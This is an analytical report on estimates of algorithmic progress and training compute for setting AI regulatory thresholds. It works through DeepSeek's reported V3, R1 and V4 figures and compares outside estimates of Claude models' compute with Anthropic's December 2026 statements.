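The newest estimates still range widely. The low-end estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) comes from training small models with the public methods and data sets of successive years, using up to 10^19 FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by 12× and better methods by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, which is about a third of the 44× expected from multiplying the two gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. Patel and Han expect their rate to be too low for large models, because some improvements matter only at scale.

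*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a high-end estimate of 60× a year. It tracks the model that had reached each capability level with the least compute to date. The estimate is a weighted average across capability levels, with weights Scher chose by judgement.

Ho has since become less confident in the 2024 result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Ho, surveys estimates with error bars from about 1.1× to 300× a year and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Unlike the 2024 figure, this guess includes improvements in training after the pre-training phase. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 calculation wrongly assumed that every laboratory used equally good methods, and might overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

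In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a weighted average of four estimates to put algorithmic progress at about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling price of using open models, because the paper is about the cost of running AI, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and others of about 6× a year, based on many benchmarks.

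| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in compute per year | 10^25 FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with public methods and data | 1.57× | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Separate inventions, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Published losses | 2.7× | 1.4 × 10^24 |
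| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5× | 8 × 10^23 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Many benchmarks | 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later training | 10× | 10^23 |
| Scher | Least compute used for each capability | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

All of these estimates show the compute needed for a given capability falling, and several put the rate between 2× and 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three sources that agree even more closely, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. The three are the 2024 paper, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the price calculation that Tadepalli uses. They measure different things, so their agreement may be partly coincidence. The estimates in the table are not fully independent either, since Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote three of them.

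A threshold meant to catch every model with a given capability has to allow for the most efficient developer, not the average one. Scher's measure comes closest to the rate a regulator needs for this. But Ho warns that estimates of this type often rest on a handful of models per capability level and can produce absurdly high rates, so this rate is also among the least certain.

### Following the largest training runs instead

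Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would avoid the problem by tying the threshold to the size of the largest training runs. For example, it could be set at a tenth of the largest known run or follow the growth trend, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend reviewing it twice a year.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that followed this trend would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years, while one that followed the 8.4-month halving time would fall to 1.4 × 10^24. These differ by a factor of about 180, so which trend the threshold follows matters much more than the uncertainty in the 2024 halving time.

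Erben and colleagues give several reasons for their choice. A regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and their projections of how many would exceed 10^25 FLOP by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Lowering the threshold would also include older models that used a lot of compute inefficiently and are no longer near the frontier. Society may meanwhile have learned to cope with capabilities that seemed dangerous. Efficiency breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so an assumed smooth rate could be wrong when accuracy matters.

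The AI Act's wording gives them some support. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve. The case for lowering the threshold assumes that the law should keep covering a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues treat this as a policy choice that technical evidence can't settle.

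Their rule would also depend on figures that are hard to verify. Many of the companies with the largest runs don't publish their compute. Outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the threshold wrong by the same factor. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

The main objection to a rising threshold is that it lets capable small models through. Erben and colleagues concede that a threshold tied to the largest runs may not capture efficiency gains, but note that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it. They would lower the threshold itself only as a last resort. But the Commission can designate only models it knows about, and a provider below the threshold doesn't have to announce its training run. The Commission might therefore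 learn what such a model can do only after its release, without the early warning that made compute attractive as a measure.

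## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what the reported compute and cost leave out

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a highly capable model trained with much less than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and published unusually detailed figures for the training run, including a cost of $5.576 million. That figure covers only the final training run, though many people quoted it as the cost of building a leading AI model.

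### What DeepSeek reported

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
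|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the total is what the run would have cost a renter. At $4 per GPU-hour, the total for the same compute would be $11.2 million.

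DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It also leaves out salaries.

### Checking the hours against the operations

The operation count uses the active parameters:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's higher threshold. One can check this estimate by working out the hardware utilization it implies. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed, the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training would allow 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so utilization was about 35%, or 33% if the hours for the later stages are included. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed and so halves the utilization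 to about 17%.

A utilization of 17% is slightly below the 20 to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical, partly because DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of the model in more precise formats, so the chips could not run at their 8-bit peak throughout. Mixture-of-experts models also send a lot of data between chips, because the experts a token needs are often on different chips. In V3, this communication would have added about as much time as the computation if DeepSeek had not found a way to do both at once.

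Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same comparison but gets 23% because it assumes a slower version of the H800. The technical report describes chips linked by NVSwitch, which suggests the faster version, so 17% is probably closer. Either way, Epoch AI finds no evidence that DeepSeek understated its costs and considers the numbers "if anything high" for a model of this design.

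An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could easily have overestimated the compute. Using the chip's 8-bit peak speed and a typical utilization of 30 to 50% gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the top of which is almost three times the operation count. Using the 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilization gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15% too high, even though most of the arithmetic was 8-bit.

Checking the reported chip-hours against the parameter and token counts has a weakness, because the hours and tokens may not be separate measurements. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000 chip-hours. The total therefore looks like it was calculated from a rounded rate, not read from a log. Outsiders can confirm the parameter counts because DeepSeek published the model, but they can't confirm the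 tokens or hours, so a developer that reported half the true figure for both would still pass the check.

For V3, the understatement would have to be much larger to matter under EU law. Reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold would have required about 45 trillion training tokens, three times the reported number. At the reported speed, training on that many tokens would have taken 165 days instead of 54.

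Counting total parameters instead of active ones is a far more serious mistake. It multiplies the estimate by 18, to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and puts V3 well above the EU threshold. The error is easy to detect from the chip-hours, because to reach that total the chips would have had to run at more than three times their 8-bit peak speed.

### How a training cost became the cost of a model

Public discussion soon omitted the technical report's qualification. When V3 came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million". This is defensible if "train" means only the final run. His post also compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many chip-hours, and this comparison is sound because the operation counts differ by about the same factor.

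Other comparisons were less careful. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's reported cost of $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published an itemized cost for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures cover the same expenses. The paper also attributes the GPU hours and cost to V3-0324, a March 2025 update, although DeepSeek reported them for the original model.

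The figure became much more widely known after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1, which was built on V3 and trained to reason at length before answering, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that public discussion often confused R1's training with V3's. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer of its chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* attributes the market's reaction to how close DeepSeek had come to OpenAI with a fraction of the training compute. V3 did use little compute for its capability, but the cost of its final training run is a poor guide to how many chips a company needs to develop such a model.

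Automated fact-checking can also introduce errors about V3's reported figures. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a system that checked a claim that training V3 had taken "2,788M" chip-hours. The system correctly flagged this figure as a thousand times too high. Training for that many chip-hours on 2,048 chips would have taken about 155 years. But the system also wrongly described the $5.6 million cost as a community estimate that DeepSeek's paper did not report. The human reviewer still marked the system's verdict as right.

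A dollar figure is also a poor guide to compute. Erben and colleagues cite a rough estimate that training with 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million. Converting V3's cost at that rate gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice V3's operation count. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $16 million.

### What the development cost

The technical report describes some of the work that the $5.576 million leaves out. In one experiment, DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic before using it for V3. It trained each of two smaller models twice on about a trillion tokens, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit. The larger model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Each of its runs would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold, and the two together would have used about 8% as much compute as V3.

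Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Other companies and universities did some of this work, so a developer's own spending would not show the full cost even if it were public.

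The best financial evidence on development costs comes from two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses those disclosures to compare final runs with the rest of research and development. It has to estimate the cost of most final runs from their FLOP, assuming 15 to 35% utilization, so the exact shares are uncertain. Applying the same method to V3's pre-training, with the GPU's peak 8-bit throughput and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, gives $2.6 to $6.1 million, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure.

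DeepSeek has not published comparable accounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had spent more than $1 billion on servers. That estimate relies on an analyst's reconstruction of how many chips they had, which outsiders cannot check, and it is much less certain than the cost of the V3 run.

The estimate also measures something different from the reported training cost, because a server lasts for years and can train many models, run them for customers or do other work for its owner. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, even the 2,048 chips used for V3 would have cost $61 million, 11 times the reported training cost. DeepSeek's figure could still be accurate, but another company couldn't expect to start from nothing and produce a similar model for $6 million.

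The missing development cost may not matter for a threshold based on the compute that went into a finished model. Erben and colleagues would not count discarded experiments, which they think contribute more to general knowledge than to any one model.

### The later figure for R1

DeepSeek initially gave no cost for turning V3 into R1. In this stage, the model wrote many answers to each question, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make the better answers more likely. Epoch AI estimated the compute for the main phase from the number of training steps, the questions per step, the answers per question and their average length:

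8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 = 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

This comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, including the compute used to generate the answers. Epoch AI estimated that all the added training cost about $1 million. It warned that the numbers of questions and answers came from an earlier DeepSeek paper and were the largest source of uncertainty.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost about $294,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. Like the V3 figure, this one was easy to misread, because it excludes the cost of training the base model, V3. Adding V3's $5.576 million brings the total for both to about $5.9 million, which still excludes research costs.

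In technical advice to the European Commission on a threshold, Erben and colleagues cited an Epoch AI estimate that R1 devoted about 20% of its compute to post-training. They used it as a sign that compute might be shifting away from pre-training. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 suggests that the estimate was about four times too high. At $2 an hour, that sum would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the hours for V3 and R1 together. The comparison isn't exact, because chips usually achieve lower utilization when a model is writing answers, so R1's share of the operations would be even smaller.

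If the chips had run as efficiently as they did on V3, R1's added training would have used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. R1's total would then be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the EU's higher threshold.

### Training on other models' output

Shortly after R1's release, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek using OpenAI's models to train its own, which OpenAI's terms forbid. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. OpenAI did not publish the evidence at the time.

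In material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek answered that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data, meaning text written by models. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which V3 could have learned from indirectly. Without access to the data, outsiders can't determine how much of this text it contained or whether all of it was included by accident.

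The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from one of its own R1-series models. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training probably do not include training that R1 model, since the reported total covers only the official training of V3.

Erben and colleagues divide the compute used in distillation into training the teacher model, generating text with it, and training the student model on that text. Whether distillation changes the compute count depends on which of these the count includes. The usual formula already includes training the student on the generated text, because that text is part of the student's training tokens.

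Generating the text takes little compute by comparison, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI estimates that the examples DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's fine-tuning totaled 6.4 billion tokens. A hypothetical teacher model with 200 billion active parameters would need 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP to generate them, less than 0.1% of V3's training compute. If it generated 100 versions of each example and DeepSeek kept only the best, the share would rise to about 8%. The same teacher would have to generate 17 trillion tokens, more than all the text V3 was trained on, to push V3's total over 10^25 FLOP.

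If the teacher's own training had taken 10^25 FLOP, counting it would put V3 over the EU threshold, however little of the teacher's text V3 had learned from. But the same teacher can generate text for hundreds of students, and there is no obvious way to divide its training compute among them. Erben and colleagues mention a data set built with 17 models, many from companies that do not disclose their compute. The researchers would exclude the compute used to produce synthetic data that other developers could reuse.

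The allegation therefore matters more for the conclusions drawn from V3 about efficiency than for its own operation count. If V3 owed part of its ability to a model that took more compute to train, its low compute figure would understate what a developer would need to reach the same level without such a model.

### The 2026 models

V3 remained the basis of DeepSeek's models for more than a year. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used V3's design, and V4 was the first to use a new one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to V4-Flash.

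| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Operation count (FLOP) | Count with total parameters (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 552 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

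Counting operations puts all four models below the EU's higher threshold. Using total parameters instead would put all four above it, and would also put V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash above the American threshold.

DeepSeek still discloses model sizes and token counts, but the introductions and training sections of its 2026 papers have no table of chip-hours and costs like V3's. Without the chip-hours, nobody can repeat the check that worked for V3.

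Even the number of active parameters has become ambiguous. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text. The larger number is the right one for training, because the model has to predict every token during training and can't skip the layers that do so. Using the smaller number would halve the training compute estimate. The main count also leaves out the image-processing part of the model, which DeepSeek trained separately on about 47 billion image-text pairs. Based on the published dimensions, that training probably took around 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the total.

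The two papers also use a different kind of FLOP when they compare the compute needed to run the models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. This is reasonable for that comparison, but a developer that counted training compute this way could nearly halve its reported total by training in 8-bit.

V4-Pro is the hardest of the four to classify because the simple formula puts its pre-training compute only 3% below 10^25 FLOP. The formula omits attention and post-training. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them as teachers for the final model. An unofficial comparison page, *DeepSeek V4*, puts post-training for the earlier V3.2 at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. If post-training added a similar share of compute to V4-Pro, the total would be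 about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some of that might not count. If a teacher no longer changes, Erben and colleagues would count the compute it uses to guide the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The V4 paper also describes only a preview, and SemiAnalysis lists a later release of V4-Pro, labelled 0813. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training, less than a tenth of what V3 took, would put the model over the threshold.

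## Claude and other closed models: outside estimates against a developer's statement

DeepSeek publishes the size of its models and the number of training tokens, so anyone can calculate the training compute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish neither for their leading models. Outsiders have to estimate the compute from news about chips, remarks about costs, or test scores, and they rarely learn how accurate their estimates were. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

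### Estimates from chips and money

In mid-2025 Epoch AI compiled a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To find candidates, its researchers checked new releases from companies with enough chips, models with high benchmark scores, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, plus another 22 that they thought were below that level but could not rule out.

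Where a developer had not published a model's size and data, Epoch AI's researchers looked for evidence about the hardware. They estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, based on second-hand reports. For Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, they estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP from the training time, the chips available and public statements by xAI and Musk. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). For scale, 100,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% utilization would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

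This method requires knowing how many chips trained a model and for how long. People who follow the industry can disagree widely about both. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports suggestions that xAI had completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26.

A company's total spending is a worse guide. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization takes about 70 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. If a tenth of the spending went into one run, the same assumptions would give about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The total doesn't show how much went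 into any one run, because it also covers experiments, other models and answering customers' requests.

The cost of a single training run is more useful for estimating compute. Willison (2025) quotes a writer whom Anthropic had contacted and told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost to estimate that training the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

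Compute is hard to estimate precisely from such a vague price. At $4 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 7.5 million hours, in which H100s at 30% utilization would perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, $80 million buys 40 million hours, or 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization. The first result is below the EU's higher threshold, and the second is about seven times that threshold. If the developer had used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, the second result would double and exceed the American threshold as well.

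### Estimates from benchmark scores

When there is too little evidence about chips or money, the remaining option is to infer compute from benchmark scores. The curves that Epoch AI fits for this purpose are S-shaped, because weak models all score badly and strong ones all approach full marks. A simplified version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where C is training compute, the logarithm is to base 10, m marks the level of compute at which a model gets half the answers right, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Solving for C turns a score into an estimate:

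log C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

The compute estimate becomes very sensitive to the score near the top of the curve. With k equal to 1, a rise in the score from 50% to 55% multiplies the estimate by 1.6, while a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 5.6. A few badly worded questions can therefore greatly change the estimate when scores are near the maximum. The researchers limit this problem by repeating the calculation for many benchmarks and taking the median.

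To test the method, they left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the missing ones.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
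| Llama 3 8B, without its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, without its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses only test scores, although seven comparisons are not many. For a regulator, the average matters less than the errors for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, which are both below 10^25 FLOP but were estimated to be above it.

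The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error because the model got unusually good results from its compute. Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3. This reduces the error for developers with similar efficiency, but not for one that is far more efficient, because there is no model with known compute from which to measure its advantage.

The curves also go out of date as training methods improve. The researchers declined to use them to estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was released later than the other models they had estimated, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

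They also excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 support that decision. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses the pre-training loss of Claude and OpenAI models. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling law paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

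| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests similar pre-training, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Someone estimating compute from a curve of score against compute would attribute the difference to a much bigger training run. They would also place o3 above GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5's lower loss suggests more pre-training. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, but there is no reason to expect it to raise scores at the same rate as pre-training. The leading models of 2026 all undergo a lot of reinforcement learning, so the benchmark method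 is now least reliable for the models that regulators most want to know about.

### How uncertain the figures are, and how few developers disclose them

The confidence labels in Epoch AI's database allow wide ranges for individual models. Llama 3.1 405B meets the conditions for "Confident", a factor of 3, which gives a range of 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, much wider than the real uncertainty for this model. The estimate for MedBERT is rated "Likely", a factor of 10. GPT-4 is rated "Speculative", a factor of about 31, which gives a range of 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Going by the label alone, GPT-4 could be above or below either the European or the American threshold.

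The list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, and the same GPT-4 estimate is "low-precision" there instead of speculative. The Grok 3 estimate is labeled "high-precision", although the evidence for it includes statements by xAI and its owner, so its accuracy depends partly on whether those statements were correct.

All 19 entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are low-precision or speculative. Eight of them, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. The researchers concluded only that these models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, based on their quality and their developers' resources. The nine high-precision entries come from other companies, including Meta, NVIDIA and ByteDance. The researchers describe the figure as directly reported by the developer for only one of the 33 models, Inflection-2, though Meta also published a total for Llama 3.1 405B.

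Coverage is better for AI models in general. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 (63%) of the 70 notable models from 2023 that had their own training run. Some of those figures are Epoch AI's own estimates, so developers disclosed totals for fewer than 44 models. Neither count includes models that companies never announced.

### What Anthropic said

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate the compute needed to train Claude. McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many had used considerably less. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan similarly argued that day that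 algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's capability than its pre-training loss.

The statement gives an upper limit for most models, without naming them or giving a total for any one. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and the small ones would be under 10^26 FLOP anyway. Several releases can also share one pre-training run, as the equal losses of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet suggest. Most releases could therefore come from only a few runs, and the year's largest run might not be among them.

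In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who has published detailed estimates of training compute, says he thinks McCandlish's wording is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. The frontier models below that threshold would then be earlier versions of Opus. The wording fits this reading as well as the more striking one, in which even Fable is below the threshold.

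The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's loss chart includes three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders can't tell from the statement how much compute went into the internal models.

### What the total might include

McCandlish did not explain in the original post how Anthropic calculates its figures. backslashN reports a later clarification on X that they include post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, that removes the biggest doubt but leaves three other questions. A total for pre-training alone could have left out a large and growing part of training.

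One question is whether the total includes compute spent on other models that helped to train this one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". McCandlish's statement, as reported, contains no such assurance for the 2026 models. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, its total, like DeepSeek-V3's, would leave doubt about how much compute another developer would need without the teacher model.

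The second is synthetic data. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists it, along with experiments and reinforcement learning, among the uses that still make compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The DeepSeek figures suggest that generating synthetic text usually adds little compute unless the developer discards most of it.

The third is the number format. If Anthropic counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, as DeepSeek did when comparing the compute needed to run its models, a count that treats the two equally could be up to twice as high. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it could settle the question with one sentence about its method.

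### Comparing the statement with outside estimates

The Claude entries in Epoch AI's list stop in 2025, so McCandlish's statement does not directly confirm or contradict any of them.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
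| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier models |

The training compute estimates for 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet come from different kinds of evidence and are almost equal. The loss figures released in December 2026 are also equal for these two models, which suggests that they did use similar amounts of compute. Both estimates could still be too high or too low by the same factor.

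Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 now looks more doubtful. Epoch reasoned that the model was larger than 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If most of the Claude models released in the following year stayed under 10^26 FLOP, the lower half of that range seems more likely. But this is a loose inference, because Anthropic could have trained a large model in 2025 and then models that used less compute.

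Nesov had made an estimate that the statement tests more directly. Working partly from the price of using the models and an assumed profit margin, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 series had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × 650 × 10^9 × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After McCandlish's post, Nesov revised this to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

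6 × 450 × 10^9 × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter count affects the compute estimate twice, because the assumed number of tokens depends on it. Reducing the parameters by 31% therefore cuts the compute by about half, and halving the ratio of tokens to parameters cuts it in half again. To keep the revised model consistent with Anthropic's prices, Nesov also had to lower the assumed efficiency of its chips when serving customers. Both the old and new values are plausible. An estimate with this many adjustable inputs can fit almost any total the developer announces, so its agreement with McCandlish's statement is not evidence that the statement is true.

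Efficiency gains could explain why outsiders guessed too high. Suppose Anthropic trained a model in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and its methods had become three times as efficient in a year, which is within the range of estimates of algorithmic progress. An estimate based on 2025 methods would put the model's compute at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but concedes that Anthropic cannot see their data. If Anthropic is more efficient, even an up-to-date curve fitted to other companies' models would overestimate Claude's compute.

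Forecasts based on past growth would have the same bias. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, assuming that the largest runs kept growing 4.6-fold a year. If Anthropic had kept to that pace, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25 FLOP) would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year later.

### Anthropic's interest in the answer

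Anthropic had reasons to want people to believe a low figure. Training a leading model with less compute than expected reflects well on the developer, and the figure also supported Anthropic's side of a policy debate. Two weeks earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of pre-training loss. Kaplan replied that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit and preferred a set of measures that includes the finished model's capabilities. Evidence that run size is a poor guide to capability supports the broader case against relying on any one number from training.

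However, a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to publicise that the American threshold misses most of its models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The proposal applies only to large developers, which weakens the motive established companies sometimes have to favour rules that weigh more heavily on small competitors.

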